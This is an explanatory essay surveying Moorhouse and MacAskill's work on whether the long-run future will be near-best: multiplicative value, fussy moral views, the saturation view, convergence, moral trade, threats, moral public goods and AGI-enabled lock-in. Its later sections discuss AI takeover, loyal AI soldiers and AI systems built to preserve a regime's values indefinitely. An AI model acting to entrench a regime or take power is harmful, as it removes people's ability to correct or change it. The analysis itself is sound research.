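Theories of wellbeing pose a similar problem. Hedonists think wellbeing consists of good experiences, while others think it also includes goods such as knowledge and friendship, or that it consists of getting what one wants. Today these theories mostly support the same goals, such as health, education and money, but they would support different ones in a civilisation that could design new minds. A hedonist might consider a universe of machines in constant bliss nearly ideal, while someone who values friendship and achievement might consider it nearly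 worthless.

The first settlers of space may take almost all the resources that will ever be available. If ownership goes to whoever arrives first, a few people could end up with nearly everything. An equal division would give large shares to people who waste them or use them to cause harm. Some environmentalists would want to leave most of the universe untouched, while other people would see that as a huge waste.

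Moorhouse and MacAskill list many more possible errors, including excessive impatience. A society that discounts the future by 2% a year gives a benefit a thousand years away about one 400-millionth of the weight it gives the same benefit today. It would use up resources early that could have done far more good later.

These examples show that no single arrangement is safe on every reasonable moral view, but they don't establish how likely each mistake is or whether it would be serious on the correct moral view.

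### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may work more like a product than a sum, so doing well in other respects may not make up for doing badly in one. For example, a world of happy, free clones might be far from ideal because it lacks diversity, however well it does otherwise. They list six scores: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021 because of the single low score.

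In the toy model, a future's score is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 1/2, so the average score is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%. A future better than three-quarters of the alternatives scores only about 3.4%.

The result changes a lot if the factors are correlated, as they might be if wise institutions tend to get everything right. With perfect correlation, all five factors have the same value *u*, and the future is worth *u*⁵, which averages 1/6, or about 17%. The table shows both cases, using the 99.99th percentile for the best feasible future.

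| | Five independent factors | Five perfectly correlated factors |
|---|---|---|
| Average value | 3% | 17% |
| Best feasible future | 64% | nearly 100% |
| Average as a share of the best feasible future | 5% | 17% |
| Chance of a mostly-great future | 0.6% | 13% |

Correlation makes a mostly-great future about twenty times more likely, and real factors would probably fall somewhere between the two cases. The number of factors matters just as much. With two independent factors, the average would be 25%, and with ten it would be 0.1%. Nobody knows how many factors there are or how they are distributed, so the model can show how *F* could be low but can't be used to estimate it.

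In the comments on his launch post, MacAskill said the model implies that concentrating power could raise the expected value of the future by increasing correlation, because a single decision-maker would tend to get everything right or everything wrong. He said he felt torn about this, but still started from a strong presumption in favour of liberal, decentralised societies.

### Fussy and easygoing moral views

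A moral view is "easygoing" if many different futures come close to the best feasible one, and "fussy" if very few do. As a rough guide, Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view fussy if mostly-great futures have less than a 1% chance of arising without more deliberate effort than people make today. They argue that almost every plausible view is fussy. They sort views by how the maximum value a civilisation could create depends on its resources.

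On unbounded linear views, such as classical utilitarianism, twice the resources can produce twice the value, without limit. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. To do well on these views, a society would also have to use its resources in almost exactly the right way, because the best uses are probably far better than typical ones. In a survey the essay cites, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about minds that don't exist yet, but those minds could differ much more than human ones do.

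Many people find linear views too extreme and prefer a bounded view, on which value has an upper limit. If the limit applies to the whole universe, however, the bounded view is linear in practice. The universe probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, so humanity can change its total value only slightly, and a curve is almost straight over such a short distance.

The limit could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. A common-sense utopia might then come close to the limit, but that depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Suppose that *x* units of good are worth *x*/(1 + *x*), where one unit is a common-sense utopia around one star, and that bad things count equally in the other direction. One common-sense utopia is then worth 1/2. Now suppose a civilisation fills all 10²² reachable stars with good lives, except for one star's worth of misery.

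- If good and bad things go through the formula separately, the good is worth almost 1 and the bad is worth −1/2. The total is just under 1/2, so the future is not mostly great. The view is fussy, because one part in 10²² was enough to spoil it.
- If the bad is subtracted from the good first, the remainder is still enormous and the future is worth almost 1. This view is easygoing.

The easygoing version has an odd consequence, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call "scale tipping". If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel a larger number of happy galaxies, the total is 0. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star raises it to 1/2, so a tiny change turns a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one. If the view sets no limit on how bad things can be, it may also favour extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of a wonderful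 one.

These are good reasons to doubt the easygoing view, but the fussy alternatives also have strange consequences. Many people would find it at least as odd that one miserable star could spoil an otherwise perfect universe. The essay makes a better case that precise versions of easygoing views are hard to construct than that fussy views are true.

### Moral uncertainty

A person who is unsure which view is right might average the values that the views assign to a future. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone with equal confidence in three views, one unbounded and two bounded. If the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each bounded view, its average value is 0.53, which makes it mostly great.

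But this average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject that assumption because it makes each view's weight depend on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers discovered that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using this method should then have cut the unbounded view's influence on familiar choices by a factor of a billion, which seems absurd.

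They compare the methods using a choice between two plans. The safe plan offers a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious plan offers a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

The simple average strongly favours the safe plan. A second method, which scales the views so that their values vary by the same amount across possible outcomes, makes the plans almost equal, with the safe one slightly ahead. A third, which compares the views in pairs and matches them wherever they seem to agree, strongly favours the ambitious plan. Moorhouse and MacAskill find the last two methods more plausible, and both give the unbounded view more influence over choices between good futures. They conclude that a person who is uncertain should also be fussy. However, they don't insist on this conclusion, and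 a choice of method that can reverse the recommendation is a weak basis for accepting a 20% risk of extinction.

### The saturation view

MacAskill's saturation view is his answer to theories on which the best future consists of copies of a single life. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), based on his work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, begins by comparing a world of many different excellent lives with an equally large world that contains only copies of the best of those lives. MacAskill thinks the varied world is better, but two common principles imply the opposite:

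1. Raise everyone in the varied world to the wellbeing of its happiest member. This improves the world, since nobody loses and almost everyone gains.
2. Replace these people with copies of the happiest member. Wellbeing is the same in every life, so a theory that looks only at wellbeing treats the two worlds as equally good.

The world of copies must therefore be better than the original varied world. MacAskill avoids this conclusion by letting the variety of experiences contribute to a world's value.

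He imagines every possible type of experience as a point on a colour wheel, with similar types close together. Each good experience shines light on its own point and the area around it. Each further similar experience adds less brightness, and the brightness at any point can never pass a fixed limit. The value of a world is the total brightness from its good experiences minus a similar total for its bad ones. In a simplified case with ten unrelated types, where *x* units of a type are worth *x*/(1 + *x*), ten units of one type are worth 0.91, while one unit of each type is worth 5 in total.

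A society that filled the universe with identical blissful minds would achieve nearly all possible value on some versions of utilitarianism, but very little on the saturation view. That view also limits how valuable any future can be, so a tiny chance of an enormously good outcome no longer outweighs every guaranteed good.

It doesn't make eutopia easy, though. In MacAskill's preferred version, each experience covers only a tiny part of the range of possible experiences, and extra copies lose little value until there are a great many. A hundred billion happy people might cover only the human part of that range. How much they would miss depends on how wide the range is, which nobody knows.

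A reader of Forethought's newsletter pointed out a disturbing implication of the view. If the relevant kinds of bliss and torment already counted as much as they ever could, it could be good to move infinitely many people from bliss to torment so that one person could have a slightly new pleasure. MacAskill admits that the view's implications for some very bad worlds are hard to accept, but he thinks any theory that avoids fanaticism has similar problems. He presents the view as a draft and does not ask readers to believe it outright.

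### Futures worse than extinction

Every factor in the toy model lies between 0 and 1, so no future in it can be worse than extinction. A real future could be worse than extinction if, for example, a civilisation created vast numbers of suffering digital minds. Allowing negative factors would not fix the model, because the product of two negative factors is positive.

The *S* × *F* formula can include bad futures, but they don't show up in a single average. Suppose 90% of surviving futures are worth 0.2 and the other 10% are worth −0.8. *F* is then 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10, the same as if every future were worth 0.10. Preventing the bad futures would nearly double *F*. If *F* were negative, reducing the risk of extinction would do harm. The supplement avoids this case by assuming *F* is positive.

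Moorhouse explained in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026) that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they consider them unimportant or very unlikely. MacAskill agrees that survival could turn out badly, and this was part of his motivation for working on flourishing. In draft work he gives suffering about 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. He still suspects, though he is far from certain, that making good futures better is usually the higher priority, because he expects future people to miss opportunities more often than they create something terrible, and because work on preventing astronomical suffering has proved difficult.

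### Accepting gambles on extinction

Moorhouse and MacAskill define how much a future is worth using gambles. A future is worth less than half as much as eutopia if a 50% chance of eutopia, with extinction otherwise, would be better than a guarantee of that future. So if the common-sense utopia is not mostly great, people should prefer a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction to a guarantee of the common-sense utopia. On linear views, even a 0.001% chance of a near-best future would be better than that guarantee.

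They reply that one outcome can be better than another even if no one is permitted to gamble on it. A person might think, for instance, that it is wrong to take enormous risks with other people's lives. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the numbers less useful for deciding what to do. Someone who rejects the gamble because the common-sense utopia seems better must, by definition, give it a high value, so their *F* may be high. If they instead object to gambling with lives, they can accept a low *F*, but then they need something besides expected value to guide their decisions. MacAskill notes that special obligations to people alive today generally favour work on survival.

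### Comparing whole futures by number

Percentages can also give the wrong impression of what a future would be like. Moorhouse worries about a "missing mood" in his and MacAskill's language. A future could be far better than the present world, full of joy, freedom and discovery, and still be worth only 0.001% of the best feasible one. Losing such a future would be a tragedy, though the percentage makes it sound barren.

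The numbers are also meaningful only if any two futures can be compared. Some philosophers think that, for some pairs of futures, neither is better and yet the two are not equally good. A world of deep religious devotion and a world of scientific discovery might be such a pair. If many pairs are like this, *F* has no definite value. Moorhouse and MacAskill set such views aside without calling them unreasonable, and the supplement's ratios do not apply to anyone who holds them.

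In the discussion thread, a reader called Rafael accepted that near-best futures are rare but questioned whether people should aim for one. He compared society to a ship already drifting through better and worse waters. Its crew could improve the ship and head for better waters nearby instead of searching for an island they will probably miss. Moorhouse answered that aiming for great futures is only a rule of thumb for increasing expected value. He hopes that following it mostly leads to the same actions as gradual improvement, such as avoiding concentrated power.

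The philosopher Gerald Gaus argued in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the best society. The distribution of power may be an example. Spreading power widely looks like the safer way to improve on the present, but if value is a product of several factors, MacAskill's point about correlation gives some reason to concentrate it.

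## Would people reach a very good future if left to choose?

Mostly-great futures could be rare among possible futures and still be likely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers try to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, considers whether people might steer towards a mostly-great future in the same way. Most people might aim for what is best, or a minority might aim for it and trade with everyone else. Or nobody might aim for it, and other motives might lead there anyway.

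MacAskill's estimate of flourishing comes from this work. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of a surviving future at less than 1% of the best feasible one. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of the new arguments, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after closer analysis. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) call trade the most likely way to get close to a near-best future and describe widespread moral agreement as "pretty unlikely". They give no separate probabilities for these possibilities and again leave aside the risk of astronomical suffering.

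### Moral convergence

The most hopeful possibility is what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "WAM-convergence", short for widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. In this scenario, given reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to bring it about. They would have to want whatever is best, even if it was unexpected. Someone lacks this motivation if, for example, they help the poor and would carry on unchanged after learning that another cause was better.

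If people would converge like this, it would hardly matter who rules, since even a world dictator would probably work out what is valuable and try to create it. MacAskill was surprised by how many of the people he talked to believed this, including some who doubt that moral facts exist.

Some evidence supports the view that people would reach a very good future if left to choose. Many moral disputes stem from disagreements about facts, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia because they expect different consequences. Prevailing views on slavery, democracy and the status of women have improved over the past few centuries, and most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies. Superintelligent advisers could correct people's factual and logical errors, and simulate how a person's views would develop over millions of years of thought.

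Moorhouse and MacAskill don't expect present agreement to last, because rival theories of wellbeing support the same goals only while technology is limited. Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after a long campaign by the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views could move further apart as they do more. Two walkers who set off from the same spot in different directions are still close together after 10 metres, but may be very far apart after 100 miles. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse model reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would make that distance ten times as large. But a random walk has no tendency to go in any particular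 direction, so the model excludes the possibility that good arguments draw people towards the same view.

Past moral progress is also weaker evidence than it seems. People judge history by present values, so they would probably see progress whichever way values had moved. If Germany had won the Second World War, modern values might be more authoritarian, and people might approve of them. Liberal values may also have spread because they suited industrial economies, which AGI would replace. Values may not even be converging now. A study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, which MacAskill and Moorhouse cite but had not checked themselves, found that acceptance of things such as divorce and homosexuality rose in Europe and the Americas over 40 years but stayed level or fell in Africa and Asia.

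Much of past moral progress came from oppressed groups organising and protesting. People kill about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't organise or protest. Digital minds may not do so either if developers train them to enjoy serving.

OscarD suggested that a few people who seek moral truth could steadily influence everyone else over many generations. Moorhouse replied that bad ideas might spread more easily than good ones. OscarD thought the truth-seekers would still help unless true ideas spread unusually poorly. This seems right if there is enough time, but their influence would come too late if people made the most important decisions soon after AGI arrived.

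Greater wealth might make people more generous, since they would run out of things to want for themselves, but the example of billionaires is not encouraging. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. However, billionaires reinvest most of their income, and their giving may be 20–50% of what they spend. But future technology would offer new selfish uses for money, and some people might want to collect galaxies.

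People may also ignore the result of their own simulated reflection. In Torges's example, someone suspects that countless years of ethical thought would lead them to give money to strangers instead of buying their partner a birthday present. They would probably still buy the present.

### Realism, antirealism and the case for seeking power

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, superintelligent AI might discover these truths, but Moorhouse and MacAskill expect most people to find the correct view strange or even alien. Some realists think that believing an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motivation to avoid it, in which case people might prefer not to learn the truth. Other realists think a person can accept a moral truth and feel no motivation to act on it. Charitable giving may illustrate both problems, since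 some people avoid hearing about their obligations to donate, while others accept them and still don't give.

Antirealists deny that there are such truths. Moorhouse and MacAskill focus on subjectivism, the view that the better outcome is the one a person prefers, or would prefer after some ideal form of reflection. For a subjectivist, "accurate" convergence means that society comes to want what that subjectivist would want after reflecting. This makes it easier for people to be motivated to pursue the better outcome, but much harder for them to agree on what it is. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians would need to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. They might also reflect in different ways, for example by giving different weight to intuition and simplicity.

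Some readers replied that, after reflection, they would want other people's preferences to be satisfied too. An antirealist who wanted this could be very happy with a future that contained many different values. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this is a reason to expect convergence, but they compare it to a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be their best friend forever, because both children may change enormously. They recognise that some subjectivists mainly want good lives for their friends and family and no horrors elsewhere. A near-best future would be easy to reach by that standard. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that many readers of their essay think this way, but plenty of other people may, and those people have much less reason to worry about convergence.

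An antirealist who expects no convergence might decide to seek as much personal power as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill respond with a rough example of a person who has a billionth of the world's power, in a future on course to achieve one hundred-millionth of what they value. If that person spent their life increasing their power a hundredfold, the future would achieve only about one millionth of what they value.

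Now suppose a reasonably large share of humans, AI systems and aliens would converge. With flourishing at 10%, raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would be worth 0.00001 × 10%, also one millionth. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a lifetime's work can do more than this. Antirealists will find the comparison persuasive if they think broad convergence is reasonably likely and care about what would happen in that case. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that it gives no reason for restraint to someone who is sure convergence won't happen, although they think there may be other reasons against seeking power.

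### Moral trade

If only a minority wants what is best, it might still get most of what it wants through "moral trade", an exchange in which at least one side is trying to improve the world. For example, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider minorities as small as one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today.

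One of their examples involves environmentalists who want to preserve nature on Earth and utilitarians who want to spread joy as widely as possible. Suppose each group values controlling everything at 100 points. The environmentalists assign 99 of these to nearby resources and 1 to distant galaxies, and the utilitarians do the reverse. The table shows what happens if the environmentalists get everything nearby and the utilitarians get everything far away.

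| Starting share of all resources | Environmentalists' points | Utilitarians' points |
|---|---|---|
| Half each | 50 before, 99 after | 50 before, 99 after |
| Environmentalists 99%, utilitarians 1% | 99 before, 99 after | 1 before, 99 after |

In the unequal case, the utilitarians offer their 1% of nearby resources in exchange for the environmentalists' 99% of the distant galaxies. The environmentalists value each share at 0.99 points, so this trade would leave them no better off. If the utilitarians asked for slightly less of the galaxies, both groups would gain. A tiny minority can therefore do extremely well through trade if the majority hardly cares about what it gives up.

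Groups could also trade because some are more patient or more willing to take risks than others. Superintelligent AI might make such trades easier by finding good deals and enforcing contracts so that nobody could break them.

Trade helps much less when both groups have linear preferences, meaning that twice the resources are always worth twice as much to them. Suppose the utilitarians' rivals want to fill every galaxy with shrines. Neither group has anything it would give up for little in return, so a minority with 1% of the resources gets about 1% of what it wants. The groups could look for something that satisfies both, such as beings who are very happy and very wise. But with two equal groups, even a perfect compromise only doubles what each group gets, and many pairs of goals, such as worshipping different gods, have no good compromise.

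Linear preferences may also become more common as people get richer and satisfy their other wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if 0.1% of people have altruistic preferences, altruists will make up about 1% of those with linear preferences. If the correct moral view is linear, its supporters might therefore start with only about 1% of the resources held by people with linear preferences.

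### Threats

An agreement that allows groups to trade may also allow them to threaten each other. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice could commit to mistreating many of them unless Bob gives her resources. Even if Bob gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without Alice.

The damage depends on how heavily bad things count against good ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that people use 1% of all resources to carry out threats. If good and bad count equally, the future is worth 99 − 1 = 98% of what it could have been. If bad things count 100 times as much, it is worth 99 − 100 = −1%, which is worse than extinction.

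Threats can do harm even when nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people who make them. A law against all threats would be difficult to write because, although courts punish blackmail and threats of violence, someone might threaten to do something legal that only the person threatened considers terrible.

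Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that if people carried out threats on even a modest scale, trade would probably lead to a mostly-great future on only a narrow range of moral views. If society could prevent threats, trade would probably do so on a wider range of views, with linear views the main exception. They admit they have not studied the problem of threats in depth. Few people write publicly about it, partly because publicity could make threats more likely.

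### Who gets to bargain

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if only a few people have power, the correct moral view may have no supporters among them. OscarD pointed out that, by luck, unusually many of them might support it instead. Concentrating power makes both outcomes more likely. This matters because people with good values can achieve a lot through trade, even with a small share of power.

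Suppose that 1% of people have the right values and that, thanks to trade, the value of the future equals the square root of their share of power. If everyone has equal power, the future is worth √0.01 = 10%. If one randomly chosen person has all the power, there is a 1% chance of a perfect future and a 99% chance of a worthless one, so the expected value is 1%. MacAskill confirmed that he and Moorhouse had intended this argument. The argument counts against his earlier point that correlation gives some reason to concentrate power. But Moorhouse added that more people with power could also mean more people able to create something terrible.

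Sharing power isn't enough if the majority can ban what a minority values most. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to laws against MDMA and psychedelics, drugs that most voters don't value but some people value highly. The timing of a bargain matters too. People who are still fairly poor might settle for a comfortable life and leave distant galaxies to others, but once they are rich they may want the galaxies as well.

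### Could self-interest be enough?

People might reach a mostly-great future without trying to, just as birds came to fly without anyone designing them to. Humanity has become much richer over the past few centuries, even though most people wanted wealth only for themselves and their families. If people also learned what was really good for them, they might create a very good world just by pursuing it.

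Moorhouse and MacAskill think people left to choose could reach a very good future if the value of a future is the total wellbeing in it, and if people who have good experiences recognise how valuable those experiences are. Everyone might then seek the same excellent experiences. But the best experiences might be possible only for minds very unlike ours, which selfish people would have no reason to create. Selfish people might also create digital servants with bad lives, or too few happy people.

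Other motives could produce some valuable things by accident. Almost any ambitious project requires knowledge, for example, and knowledge may be good in itself. But someone who wants books only to be well read will own fewer than someone who wants as many as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore expect that if nobody steers towards the good, the future will miss most of the value it could have had, though it might still be far better than the present.

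### Moral public goods

Most people are neither purely selfish nor devoted to doing whatever is best, and a small amount of concern from each of them could have a large combined effect. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor, argues that such goods could attract most of a society's resources even if everyone cares far more about something else.

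Suppose ten people each have 100 units of resources. A unit spent on a monument to oneself is worth 1 to its owner and nothing to anyone else. A unit spent on a new civilisation full of happy people is worth 0.2 to each of the ten.

| | Value to one person who builds a monument | Value to one person who contributes everything |
|---|---|---|
| The other nine build monuments | 100 | 20 |
| The other nine contribute everything | 280 | 200 |

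Each person does better by building a monument, whatever the others do. If all ten do this, each gets a monument worth 100 to them. If they all contribute to the new civilisation instead, it is worth 200 to each of them. The group builds something completely different in the second case, even though its members are just as selfish. Contributing is better for everyone only if the group is large enough. With only four people, the new civilisation would be worth 80 to each of them, less than a monument.

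Christiano's earlier *Moral public goods* describes the problem using a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants, where each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants. A coin does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble, but each noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about themselves, so no noble gives. If a tax took one coin from every noble and gave it to the peasants, each noble would lose one coin, but the peasants would receive 1,000. By each noble's own values, that is worth 1,000 × 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 10 coins to them.

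The gains can be much larger in a future society. Forethought imagines a million people who value simulations of themselves 1,000 times as much as a shared good. If they all fund the shared good instead, each is 1,000 times better off by their own standards. This works with linear preferences, for which ordinary trade between groups produces little gain.

In a second example, 10 billion people share $100 trillion, and each values self-simulations 5 billion times as much as the shared good. If they coordinate, they spend $99 trillion on the shared good and the rest on basic needs. If they don't coordinate, they spend nothing on the shared good. A dictator who owned everything would also spend nothing on it. MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor therefore favour spreading power widely while keeping governments that can tax people.

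They had hoped that voluntary contracts could replace taxes, but free riding can make these contracts fail. In one example from their model, 1,000 people are each asked to promise $1 to a shared good that they value 1% as much as their own projects, and nobody pays unless at least 90% sign. The contract succeeds only about a third of the time, because everyone hopes that enough others will sign without them. With 100 million people who value the shared good 0.001% as much as their own projects, the contract almost never succeeds, even though success would bring each person a benefit worth $900 for every $1 they paid. A future person might even change their own values so that they stopped caring about the shared good, which would excuse them from paying.

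Some people might cooperate without a contract. The universe may contain a vast number of beings who make decisions in similar ways, so one person's funding a shared good is evidence that many others are funding it too. People who treat this as a reason to contribute can't expect to free-ride, because keeping their money would be evidence that the others were keeping theirs. Even a dictator would have this reason to contribute. The argument depends on a disputed theory of rational choice and on guesses about how closely distant minds resemble ours.

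The result also depends on people's preferences. People today often seem to give a fixed share of their money to good causes, and they rarely give more when they learn that a charity is unusually effective. If future people do the same, making shared goods effectively cheaper won't increase spending on them. In some models, a dictator spends more on shared goods than a population that can't coordinate, because one person's private wants are easier to satisfy than everyone's. Spreading power among people who can't coordinate could therefore make things worse.

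People might also fund the wrong things. They could agree to punish wrongdoers excessively or to leave large parts of space empty. Nationalists who value their country's benefit 100 times as much as humanity's would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with 10 billion people worldwide. Antirealists should welcome coordination if most people's values will end up close to their own, but they have less reason to if they expect to be in a minority. Realists might hope that many people will place at least some value on what is objectively best, but people may still prefer to fund minds like their own even when other minds could have better lives.

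### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai's point that people disagree about which arguments are better also matters for convergence and for choosing worthwhile things to fund together. Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and philosophy, added in the same comment on MacAskill's viatopia essay that most people lack both the mental capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. AI may not help enough, in Dai's view, and a solution would require a breakthrough in "metaphilosophy", the study of how to do philosophy, that everyone finds convincing.

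Dai also argues that people often adopt moral views to gain status. Admitting this would usually lower a person's status, so people avoid discussing it, and better philosophy may not change that.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic, giving about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. One proposal starts with human philosophers grading AI systems on their reasoning. The best of these then grade a more capable generation, and so on. This relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. But philosophers who disagree about what good reasoning is would also disagree about the first set of grades. Moorhouse conceded in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that this makes moral reasoning harder to train than other skills.

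The researcher Carl Shulman proposes that developers train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways and test them on questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics and forecasting. They would then put moral questions to the most accurate systems, so philosophers would not have to choose the method. This is a better answer to Dai, but Bentham's Bulldog recognises that methods that work for forecasting may not work for ethics, where reaching the right answer may depend on starting with the right intuitions. People would also have to accept the result. One reader predicted that superintelligent AI will tell us moral realism is false, and that philosophers such as Bentham's Bulldog will refuse to believe it.

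Dai would like to pause AI development now, partly to allow time for work on metaphilosophy. A commenter in the discussion thread argued that a pause might do ten times as much good once AI could help with such problems. That depends on AI becoming good at philosophy before people start relying on it for important decisions, which Dai doubts.

Another possible answer is that people don't need to agree about ethics to live well together. Shulman has argued that much of moral practice exists so that people with different values can coexist, and that most forms of utilitarianism ignore this. Moorhouse similarly suggested that someone whose goals require others to give up very little could expect a great future through trade, even if most people never shared their values. This makes Dai's problem less urgent for people with modest goals, but people with linear preferences would still need many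 others to share at least some of their values.

None of these replies deals with status. Competition for status can reward careful reasoning, as it sometimes does in science, but it can also reward supporting whatever one's group admires. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that people might vote to show loyalty to their group, in which case taxes for moral public goods would pay for whatever those voters wanted to be seen supporting.

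## Could choices made now still shape the distant future?

People might not reach a very good future by default, but longtermists have reason to act on this now only if their actions have lasting effects. Most human decisions don't seem to have them. If two medieval towns fought over a bridge, the result mattered to the people who lived there, but nobody could have used it to predict anything about life today. Extinction looks like an exception, because a species that dies out never comes back. Some longtermists conclude that they should try to prevent extinction and accept whatever future follows.

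In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill answers this objection, which he calls the worry that effects "wash out". He looks for persistent path-dependence, meaning events that could easily have gone another way, whose effects would last for a meaningful part of civilisation's lifetime, and which change how good we should expect the future to be. His earlier test in *What We Owe the Future* covered an event's significance, its persistence and whether the same result would have come about anyway (summarised in Jakob, *Visualizations of the significance*, 2022). The newer test also explicitly requires predictability.

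### Is extinction a special case?

MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there is a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe. If both chances are 50%, the chance that neither happens is 25%. If the replacements would be as good as a human civilisation on average, preventing extinction does only a quarter of the long-term good it would do if nothing could replace us.

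AI takeover is even less of a special case, since the AI systems would probably build a civilisation of their own. Anyone who thinks takeover is bad in the long run must believe that this civilisation would be worse than a human one. MacAskill sees no strong reason to make that judgement while refusing to judge whether the world would go better with the United States or China dominant.

His probabilities are guesses, and a sceptic could reply that AI-led futures differ from human-led ones far more than human-led ones differ from each other. But that reply requires comparing the quality of civilisations, which the sceptic considers impossible.

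### Lock-in and path-dependence

Ord describes lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilisation are almost impossible to change. His definition excludes the case of a ruler who could reform society at any time but never will. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (Forethought, 2023), uses a broader definition, under which a feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards.

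On this definition, a locked-in society can keep changing, for example by alternating between boom and bust forever. MacAskill treats lock-in as a large amount of predictable path-dependence and draws no sharp line between the two. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might later change a great deal, but the distant future could still depend on which country had become dominant.

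### What has kept societies changing

History seems to be evidence against anything lasting that long. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list the main reasons governments have changed, but they and MacAskill also describe developments that could remove each one.

| Source of change | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government, or weapons that make defence much easier than attack |
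| Ageing and death | New leaders changed communist ideology in the Soviet Union and China | Much longer lives, or AI copies of leaders |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Technological maturity, when nothing important is left to invent |
| Rebellion | Soldiers launch coups or refuse to stop them | AI soldiers and officials that stay loyal |

Other technologies would give people more control over what later generations value. Most future beings will probably be AI systems, and whoever designs them can choose their preferences. MacAskill therefore expects that a future dictator's subjects would sincerely support the regime, so it would not need to watch them. Democracies could have a milder version of the problem. If moral progress happens partly because each generation grows up with somewhat different views, parents and companies could end it by designing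 their successors to share present values. People might also edit their own minds. A believer could choose to become incapable of doubt, and someone who adopted a preference such as "obey my teacher, and keep wanting to" would not want to remove it later.

The evidence on ageing suggests that removing one source of political change may not make control last much longer. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, indicates that if nobody aged, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Rivals and rebels would still remove most dictators. Lasting control probably requires several of the developments in the table at once.

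MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in a slot. Finnveden and his colleagues similarly argue that if a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the cumulative chance passes 99% within 5,000 years. Both arguments assume that such states exist. History can't confirm this, and the failures of past empires are only weak evidence against it, because no government has ever had AGI.

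### Could AI preserve a regime's values?

*AGI and Lock-in* makes the most detailed case that a society could remain in one state permanently. It claims that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

The institution must first keep an exact record of its values. Written text is a poor way to do this, since nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a dilemma they never considered. An AI system that had learned the values thoroughly could answer such questions, and its owners could copy it exactly. To correct small errors, they could store several copies and use whichever version most of them agree on. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001%. The same method works for computation,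 with a manageable increase in the number of steps. A calculation with *w* steps needs roughly *w* log *w* steps when protected against errors. A meteor could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would keep others elsewhere.

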